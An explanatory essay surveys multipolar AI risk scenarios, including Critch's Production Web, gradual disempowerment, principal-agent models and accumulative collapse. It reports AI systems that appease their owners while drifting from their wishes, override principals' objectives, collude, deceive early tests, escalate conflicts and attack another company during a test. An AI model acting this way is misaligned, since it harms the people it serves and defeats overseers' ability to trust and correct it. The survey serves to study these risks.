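Christiano posted his 2021 story partly in response to Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which puts more weight on competition. In Critch's main story, the "Production Web", software companies sell AI assistants that recommend business decisions. Managers find that the assistants can run their staff directly. Automated companies negotiate faster and produce more cheaply, so the others have to copy them or fall behind.

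Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other, until they form a network that needs nothing from outside. Their objectives loosely amount to maximising production, although no person can read them in detail. The companies supply people with plenty of cheap goods, so they are hard to challenge under competition law based on harm to consumers. Even their own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the network for basic needs and cannot shut it down. It gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

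Critch then changes who does what, but all the versions end in the same way. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up with the network, whereas in the original the companies abandon banks for digital currencies. Countries with strict rules relax them as business moves to countries with looser ones.

He calls this sort of pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that persists whichever actor fills each role. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading one friend not to go can be harder than persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

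In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going, since faster companies grow at the expense of slower ones. If a regulator closed one company or corrected its AI, a rival would take over its customers. Critch therefore wants researchers to work on the goals of individual systems and also on agreements and rules that reduce the competitive pressure on all companies.

His story of a "flash war" has the same structure. Two countries deter each other by promising to retaliate with full force, and one country's detection system reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version a machine launches the retaliation, and in the other a person does, following public instructions. Having a person launch it makes no difference here, because the danger comes from the policy of answering any apparent attack with annihilation.

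The "flash economy" is a version of the Production Web that takes little more than a year. A fictional company called CoinMart invents a digital currency and, to encourage people to use it, gives away software that bargains automatically. Developers use the software to build autonomous organisations that arrange deals for a commission. Dozens of these exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They give away houses, and they give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise press for regulation. In the second year, three of them divide the Earth between them and start covering it with factories that build more factories, each producing five a day. At that rate, one factory could become about 60 million in ten days.

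Those figures are fictional, and Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen. The fast version adds a reason why governments might be slow to act. These organisations appear to benefit everyone, whereas a pandemic looks like an emergency from the start.

### Harm with nobody responsible

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to society by who is accountable for the AI technology involved. Andrew Critch wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety. They ask a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to six types of harm:

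1. No single group is mainly accountable for the technology.
2. Its creators did not expect it to have a major effect on society.
3. They expected a major effect, but not a harmful one.
4. They foresaw the harm and accepted it for the sake of profit or influence.
5. Criminals or other non-state groups intended the harm.
6. A state intended it.

A short story illustrates the first type. Scientists release a free algorithm that predicts things about people from public information, and employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of them can't find work and start stealing. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests makes the next predictions more pessimistic. The scientists, employers and police each have their reasons, and none of them planned the result.

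Critch and Russell argue that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way, and use the Production Web to show how. They compare it to the fossil fuel industry, which people built but now struggle to regulate, and to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and have to defend the trees. Checking companies separately may therefore not be enough. Similarly, food regulators limit lead because the amounts in many meals can add up to cause damage, even though no diner would notice the lead in any one meal.

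The earlier taxonomy doesn't establish how bad this type of harm could become. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the earlier work doesn't explicitly consider the death of all humans. Responsibility also depends partly on the law. A legislature could make directors liable for what their automated companies do together, much as it can make every factory on a river pay for the pollution. That would give directors a reason to look for the problem, although in Critch's stories countries with such laws would lose business to those without them.

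### Is competition the cause?

Critch's stories seem to show that competition could destroy humanity even if each AI system served its owner well, but Christiano disagrees. He argues that every machine in the Production Web knows it could do something much better for its owners and does not do it. A company has to invest heavily to survive, but it can still use the proceeds as its shareholders wish. If the shareholders were running out of oxygen, an AI chief executive that really worked for them would try to get them some.

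Critch answers that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. At first the board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act alone more often, while wishing that other boards would stop doing the same. Suppose each concession makes the company follow its owners' wishes 1% less closely. After 100 concessions, only 37% of the original alignment is left, although no single concession seemed important.

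Christiano replied that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants. To that extent he and Critch are describing the same failure, but they disagree about what researchers should do. Christiano wants them to make AI systems more faithful to their owners. Critch thinks companies already have strong reasons to work on that, and that an extra researcher would do more good by helping companies and countries reach agreements.

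Another participant in the discussion thought the ending implausible if AI advisers were even moderately honest. They would warn the American and Chinese governments, among others, that everyone was about to die, and a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down. This seems a strong objection to the last stage of the Production Web. Competition explains why people would deploy systems they can't check, but not why none of those systems would give a believable warning. The extinction Critch describes therefore probably requires serious misalignment as well as competition. A milder loss of influence might not require such misalignment. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, people lose influence even though AI does what its owners ask.

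### Would smarter agents be worse?

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act on their behalf. The principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, and a contract can't cover every possibility. A contract for a crop of peas, for example, may not specify what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes this relationship as a model for AI, whose developers also can't define the right behaviour for every situation.

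Hanson used the same research against Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra pay they get because the principal can't fully monitor them. Hanson expects these rents, and the other losses from imperfect agents, to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 10 of it, then when an agent produces 200 the principal should lose about 20, leaving 180 instead of 90. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which is as intelligent as an agent can be, and the losses in their models are still modest. Hanson suspects that a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king, would be better off with more capable advisers.

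Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They agree that the research doesn't show smarter agents causing catastrophic losses, but they conclude that it provides little evidence either way. Economists rarely study a principal who is less capable than the agent. After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they can't show whether an AI might find a harmful action that nobody had considered.

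Christiano said that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, and people would lose relative influence even as their own wealth grew. Suppose people own 99 of the world's 100 units of wealth and later own 200 out of 500. They are about twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 99% to 40%. This matters if people and AI systems later come into conflict, or if people care about who shapes the future. Principal-agent models cover what an agent earns, but not what it does with the money afterwards.

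Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson's example with historical cases in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. The ten-year-old King Athitayawong of Ayutthaya reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that losses look modest in economics because courts and police punish the worst betrayals, and that nobody can count on institutions to do this with powerful AI. These cases prove little by themselves, however. A commenter noted that it would be more useful to compare how often advisers overthrow child rulers and adult ones, which would show whether a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely.

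Carlier and Davidson think people would soon stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. That is reasonable if people can tell when a system has broken an agreement, but in Christiano's second story they can't, because other AI systems produce all the evidence. Competition between AI systems could also keep rents low, since a customer could hire whichever system asked for the least. This works less well if the competitors are copies of one model and find it easy to collude.

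More recent work applies the theory directly to AI agents. Phelps and Ranson (2023) found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agents with covert goals are a standard case of hidden information and conflicting interests, for which economists already have concepts and tools. Neither shows that the losses grow faster than the benefits as agents become more capable, which is the evidence Hanson asked for.

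Hanson is right that anyone who expects such losses has to explain why AI would be different from other agents. Part of the explanation may be in his own summary of the research, which says agents are harder to manage when, among other conditions, their actions are hidden from both the principal and other agents, and when they can easily coordinate. Both conditions are present when a factory that nobody understands colludes with its auditors.

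## People losing influence without any AI seizing power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In the previous scenario, by contrast, people lose control partly because AI systems produce results that look good but aren't. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only when people believe them and pass them on. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, the pressure to serve people would weaken, even if nobody intended it to.

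David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, put it more briefly in a January 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

### Six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
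3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

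The second claim matters most, and it is hard to test because no society has been able to do without people. Pensioners are one partial case, since they do little paid work and most rich countries treat them fairly well. But they also vote, own property and have children who work, so their treatment is a poor guide to a country where nobody's work is needed.

The third claim is also weaker than it may sound, because a government that stops needing its citizens loses one reason to treat them well but doesn't gain a reason to treat them badly. That reason has to come from the fourth claim, which Duvenaud illustrates with clickbait. Its producers know it wastes their viewers' time, and many viewers regret watching it, but producers who make longer educational videos instead lose views. If every producer had a perfectly obedient AI, they would probably just use it to make more effective clickbait.

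### Wages and spending

Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. People therefore do much of the economy's work and, as customers, decide much of what it makes. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because they want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. If AI does her work instead, she loses her wages and, unless someone replaces them, her influence as a customer.

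Labour's share of income stayed near 60% while machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. This seems to count against the argument that AI could reduce people's influence by replacing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the sums, for example, but somebody has to know which sums to do. If AI can do the remaining work too, displaced workers have fewer other jobs to move into.

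Many economists would answer that there is always more useful work. Even a worker who is worse than a machine at everything can be worth hiring if the machine's time is more valuable elsewhere. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but points out that employing people is a lot of trouble. Few companies would want to hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. The principle also doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone could live on.

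Companies might replace workers with AI before it is better than people at everything, because they can copy a trained AI system but not a trained accountant. They also don't have to pay an AI system a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. Strikes also become less effective when an employer can run more copies of a model.

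### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Governments also depend on their citizens for tax revenue, educated labor and a willing army. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, treat this dependence as a major reason states became more responsive to their citizens. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education to develop their economies, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

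If AI companies produced most of a country's wealth, they would also pay most of its taxes. Automated police would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they started. If AI also wrote and interpreted the laws, citizens might need its help to use them.

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. This supports the idea that people lose influence when the state needs them less, but not that they would lose all of it, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs human soldiers, officials and doctors, and a state run by AI might not.

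*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces. In an arms race, a government that turns down better AI weapons looks irresponsible, but each new system makes operations harder for people to oversee. The paper suggests that countries might still want people to stay in command of both their own and enemy forces, because fully autonomous weapons could pursue military objectives without compassion.

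Gradual loss of influence could also make a sudden loss easier. If a man announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know to check, and he has to persuade a lot of officers to obey him. Neither obstacle would exist if a few administrators controlled a robot army. Duvenaud thinks a gradual weakening followed by a coup or some other rapid loss of power is most likely, although "Gradual Disempowerment," which he co-wrote, argues that the gradual part could be enough by itself.

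### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Some spread because they are useful, as recipes are, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Both kinds have needed people to hold them and pass them on, and a group whose beliefs ruined it usually lost out to other groups. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex.

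AI could remove this limit because it can create ideas and pass them on by itself. An early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. A few lines of text could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. The character did little harm. It spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

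*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, argues that people would still choose what to watch and read, that those who chose badly would visibly suffer, and that others would copy the people who were doing well. Kulveit replied in the comments that culture also shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence the choices that are supposed to keep culture in check.

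Another participant doubted that producing most of the culture would be such an advantage. The French court read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions, because no writer who flattered aristocrats was as witty. AI would make witty writing cheap to produce, so groups that wanted people to keep power might pay for only 1% of new content and still make it as entertaining as the other 99%. This is a good reply if people want to hear that side, but it helps less if they have already come to prefer the other side.

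### From less influence to none

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer but direct a shrinking share of resources | Land, energy or food becomes too expensive for them |
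| State | Services improve and elections continue, but politicians depend on AI advice | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat, and they can't resist |
| Culture | Human art flourishes in a niche while AI makes most of what people see | People can't follow the culture around them, or it turns them against their own interests |

The paper compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

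In Duvenaud's account for 80,000 Hours, relative disempowerment could be pleasant for a long time. People could live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows, until land, energy or another basic resource runs short. If that economy doubled every two years, it would be about 1,000 times larger after 20 years, and an acre that supports one family could be worth far more as a site for computers. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses that are bigger than they need.

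His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so AI could leave it to people and give up very little. Duvenaud asked who would promise to do that. He said a united city government might protect a nearby forest for the sake of its monkeys, but without such a government, whoever lives at the edge of the forest has a good reason to clear a little more of it.

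*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says people would be unlikely to survive for long after such a handover. Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is plausible, which seems closer to what the argument can support. Keeping people alive might take very few resources, but somebody with power would have to be willing to provide them.

### When the state pays everyone

The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Chin, who models how lost jobs could lead to lost autonomy, also concludes that much of the work would be making sure people's needs are met. But Kulveit and colleagues use the tax-funded income as an example of how repairing one system can damage another.

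Suppose a citizen pays $15,000 a year in tax and receives public services worth $12,000. If enough people like her stopped working, the government would run out of money. After automation, she pays nothing and receives $50,000. If she and a million others now refuse to cooperate, the government loses no revenue and can threaten to stop their payments. She is better off than before, but she now depends on the government for her income and has much less leverage over it.

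Duvenaud also expects the payments to turn many citizens into full-time activists, because campaigning for a larger payment would be the only way to get ahead. This constant pressure would give the government a reason to limit citizens' influence. The government would also have to decide who qualifies for the payments, which might mean restricting how many children people have.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a way to keep people's income from depending on the government renewing it each year. The state could give everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Kulveit objected that investments are worth nothing unless the state enforces property rights. The critic replied that this is just as true now.

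A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, and a government that took everyone's savings would damage the economy that funds it. After full automation, she could not earn them back, and the government would no longer need her work. A permanent share of capital seems safer than an annual payment, since confiscating property takes more effort than letting a benefit shrink, but it would not restore workers' ability to earn or the government's dependence on them.

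### Who would own the machines

The proposal is part of a broader objection that people would lose their wages but keep their capital. If AI systems can't own property, all income goes to human owners. If they can earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. The critic also sees no reason competition would force owners to give property to AI, since an owner can tell her AI to make as much money as possible and keep the money herself.

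The best reply is that owning most of today's wealth doesn't guarantee a large share of tomorrow's. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Duvenaud pointed out in January that ordinary savers had no direct way to invest in Anthropic or xAI. He also doubts that AI systems would go without property rights forever if they became the most productive and persuasive members of society.

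Ownership can also become a formality. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how they are set or spent. A commenter objected that kings did not lose power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew the same could happen to them. If so, the monarchy's decline resembles an AI takeover more than a gradual loss of control.

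The objection about capital is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but people who own almost nothing could still lose theirs. The critic accepts this and expects a few people to end up with most of the power. The critic thinks that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Most people might not notice for a long time whether a small elite was in control or no one was, but an elite would still be able to change course.

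### Honest advice and its limits

The critic also asks why the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power. If alignment is solved, they can have truthful, superintelligent assistants that warn them. Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it might not be enough.

Everybody can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with a world war. Suppose ten companies have people review their AI systems' decisions. A company that drops this review saves $5 million a year, but it makes the market harder to understand, which costs each of the ten companies, including itself, $1 million a year. Each company therefore gains $4 million by dropping the review, whatever the others do, but if all ten drop it, each ends up $5 million worse off. An honest adviser would tell its company to drop the review unless the others agreed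 to keep theirs.

Ten companies could probably reach such an agreement. The critic makes a similar point about AI, where only a few companies and states lead the field and they deal with each other repeatedly. Thousands of companies in rival countries would find it much harder to agree.

Duvenaud's other reason is that ordinary people may not be allowed fully loyal AI advisers. Few governments would tolerate an AI that was very good at organising protests against them. Officials might therefore have AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else has a restricted version.

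Kulveit adds that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. An AI aligned with the American government as an institution might leave officials approving whatever the AI decided. An AI aligned with the president personally would turn the republic into a dictatorship, and other parts of the state would resist. The critic asks why officials in the first case wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's goals.

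Much of this dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit takes it to mean that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees that if it meant acting on what all of humanity would want after careful thought, the convincing versions of his scenario would require misalignment or some people gaining power over the rest.

### Could voters stop it?

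The critic thinks much of the work can wait because the process is slow enough for people to study it as it unfolds and respond with the help of better AI. Jedlička similarly complains that gradual scenarios leave out people's resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would be losing the influence they needed to respond, while the companies that replaced them gained it. A country that limits AI may also fall behind one that doesn't, so the richest economies could end up in the countries where people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps. A follow-up, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), adds short-sighted policy to the list of causes.

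Voters may also see no reason to act while their lives are improving, but they don't have to respond to the first sign of trouble. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Voters could therefore act late and still regain their influence, provided that a newly elected government could replace the AI systems that run its tax office, courts and army. A country could test whether this is possible by practising the switch, as hospitals do with their backup generators.

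### Rich but powerless

Wiblin mentioned in the 80,000 Hours interview that some people think the paper's scenarios are likely but not necessarily undesirable. The critic sympathizes with part of this view, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to a wiser, well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake. Chin and colleagues also argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI.

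Whether people can reverse a decision to delegate seems more important than who makes the daily choices. A saver who lets a fund manager pick her investments can still withdraw her money. If she could never withdraw it or change the manager's instructions, she would have lost control of it, even if the fund did well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes ordinary delegation from permanently losing any means to revise it.

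To be an existential catastrophe, the loss has to be drastic as well as permanent. If AI used the world's resources roughly as people would have wanted, not much would be lost. In the critic's strongest version of the scenario, people have to rely on AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of what they produce to worthless ends. Everyone might live comfortably, but humanity would lose almost everything it could have achieved.

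### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much popular content it creates. In politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

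Surveys of how many companies use AI don't measure how much influence people have lost to it. A company that uses AI to draft emails and one that lets it choose suppliers both count as users, although only the second has handed over a decision. Adoption could therefore be high while people keep all their authority, or low even though a few large companies have given much of it away.

Early effects of AI might appear in employment among young workers, because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. But a fall in their employment could mean that AI is doing the work, that employers expect it to do so soon, or that the economy is weak. None of these would show that people were losing political influence. Good news, such as rising wages, is just as hard to interpret. In an illustrative model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks but collapse before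 it takes over the last ones.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a smaller scale, in people's actual use of chatbots. It counts deferring to a chatbot as harmful only when this leads to an outcome such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't really the user's own. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Employment figures from that stage might show some workers gaining at the expense of others, but they would be little help in predicting whether both groups would later lose out to machines.

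Because the argument is compatible with both rising and falling wages, changes in wages can't test it. A better test would be to compare governments that get much of their revenue from AI companies with similar governments that still rely on taxing wages. If the first group became less responsive to voters, that would support the comparison with oil states. If labour's share of GDP stayed near 60% long after AI could do most office work, the third claim would still be untested, but there would be much less reason to worry about it.

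## Smaller harms that build up to a collapse

In accumulative collapse, AI first does many kinds of limited damage, such as fraud, unemployment and cyberattacks, and each leaves society a little less able to cope with the next. Then a shock that society could once have absorbed makes it collapse permanently. Power stations, banks and hospitals stop working, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may keep working after people have lost control of them.

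The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh set out this scenario in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls an existential risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. A risk is accumulative if it comes from a series of smaller disruptions, "collectively and gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Greenhouse gases work similarly, since no single emission matters much but the total changes the climate. The final collapse can still be sudden after this slow weakening.

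This scenario doesn't require any AI system to be superintelligent or to seek power. Researchers usually classify the disruptions involved as ethical or social risks and discuss them separately from human extinction.

### From a small fault to a collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect each other, to divide the process into four stages:

1. **Disturbance.** Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
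2. **Spread.** The fault reaches other systems that depend on the model, much as the failure of one power station can overload others.
3. **Amplification.** Systems build on each other's errors, or an effect feeds back into its own cause. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. **Irreversible transition.** Past some threshold, one more small disturbance changes the whole system, as a little more pressure shatters a glass.

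Chin cites the theory of "normal accidents", according to which minor failures can combine into a disaster in a complex system whose parts depend closely on each other, even if each part seems to work as intended.

A simple calculation shows how slow weakening can produce a threshold. Suppose that each failure causes *m* further failures on average. If *m* is less than 1, a single fault leads to an average of

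1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *m*)

failures in total, including the first.

| Further failures caused by each failure (*m*) | Average total from one fault |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| More than 1 | Can keep growing until little is left to fail |

Years of minor harms might raise *m* from 0.5 to 0.9, and the same fault would then do five times as much damage. A much smaller rise, from 0.9 to 0.99, would multiply the damage by a further factor of ten. Someone who judged the danger by the size of past accidents would therefore underestimate it most just before the collapse.

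### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the scenario with a thought experiment she calls the "perfect storm". In it, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life by 2040, and five kinds of harm have been growing for years: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance that erodes trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals hack household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use networks of them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income might have helped, but companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The world economy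 has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cut off essential services and bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable. People protest and riot, and years of propaganda have left them too divided to restore order. AI errors that had seemed minor now disrupt healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

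The earlier break-ins are the disturbances, and shared networks spread the damage from homes to power grids. Distrust and unemployment then amplify the damage by turning a repairable blackout into a conflict that keeps engineers from restoring power. The role of the other harms in the story is less clear. For example, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, but no pathogen plays a part in the collapse.

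The choice of trigger is a bigger problem. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so the story doesn't show that the collapse depended on the earlier harms. The accumulative hypothesis is that a modest shock could cause a collapse after years of smaller harms have weakened society. A better illustration would use a trigger that people today would survive fairly easily, such as a week-long blackout in one country.

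### When AI systems make each other's failures worse

The story also leaves out much of how AI systems would amplify each other's failures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen and divides failures among interacting AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which required it to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which required it to pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

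In a conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues cite simulations in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five language models tested escalated disputes to some extent, even when the simulation began neutrally and peaceful options were available.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using algorithms to set prices. Where two sellers competed, adopting the algorithms raised profit margins by 28%, which suggests the algorithms had learned to keep prices high.

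Any of these could make a blackout worse. If two neighbouring power grids had AI controllers trained on different emergency rules, each controller might wait for the other to cut demand first, and both grids would fail. AI systems that advise generals might treat the blackout as the start of an attack. Pricing algorithms could make fuel for generators more expensive just when hospitals needed it.

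Information can also degrade as it passes between systems. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles at first, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Harmful instructions can spread even faster. In another study Hammond and colleagues cite, a single doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges, which would take only about 20 rounds if the number of compromised agents doubled each round.

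These results show that amplification is possible, but they are a poor guide to how strong it would be in 2040. The researchers deliberately taught the driving models incompatible rules, and GPT-3.5 is very weak by today's standards. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because those come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents may act on the same incentives more effectively.

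People can also interrupt amplification. During the Flash Crash of 2010, trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, but a temporary halt in trading helped stop the fall in prices. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for AI systems in other critical areas. This will be harder outside finance, since closing a hospital for a few minutes would do much more harm than closing an exchange.

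### Why would people not rebuild?

Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its population, and Germany and Japan rebuilt within decades of the Second World War. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

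That explains why a collapse might spread around the world, but not why it would last. Covid-19 is an awkward example, because most economies recovered within a few years. After a local disaster, however, people elsewhere can send food, engineers and spare parts. Nobody could do this if every region had collapsed.

Recovery also depends on how often the shocks come. Suppose each shock destroys 10% of a country's original infrastructure, and people can rebuild 2% a year. The country recovers completely if shocks come every ten years, but if they come every three years, it loses a net 4% of the original infrastructure each cycle, or 40% over 30 years. Kasirzadeh allows for this pattern of temporary recoveries amid increasing fragility.

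Even then, people could start to catch up once the shocks stopped, unless they had also lost the ability to rebuild. That could happen if AI had run the power grid for so long that few engineers knew how to operate it by hand, if a war killed too many of the people with the necessary skills, or if a pathogen kept returning. Any of these could make a collapse permanent, but Kasirzadeh doesn't show that one of them would. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential.

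### The case for resilience

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists sceptical of claims about superintelligence, say they expect AI to worsen inequality, surveillance and distrust. They say their concerns roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, but they consider these harms "unlikely to be existential", though extremely serious. They also place less emphasis than she does on cyberattackers, and more on ordinary companies and governments that use AI to advance their own interests.

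Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show its true probability to be zero. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that an asteroid had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. Measurements could not settle the chance of nuclear war this way, because it depends on unpredictable events. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is more like the asteroid. They also think nobody would give an AI system important work until it had done well at less important work. For example, a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could run a factory.

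A speculative risk can still justify precautions, as would an asteroid that might be on course for the Earth. The argument that AI systems will earn trust gradually also has a gap, because a deceptive system would try to pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better AI will help to solve. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had trusted the agents with important work.

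Their policy advice doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They argue that defences against one future can make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power. More people could defend themselves if AI were widely available, but this could also release a system nobody can control. They therefore reject such restrictions and recommend resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope better with whatever happens. Examples include securing critical infrastructure, filtering fraudulent email and screening orders for materials that could be used in biological weapons.

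The calculation above helps explain the appeal of resilience. Reducing *m* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average damage from a fault, whether it began with a criminal, a software bug or a misaligned AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience is also important for diffuse harms, and acknowledges that this point should have been made clearer.

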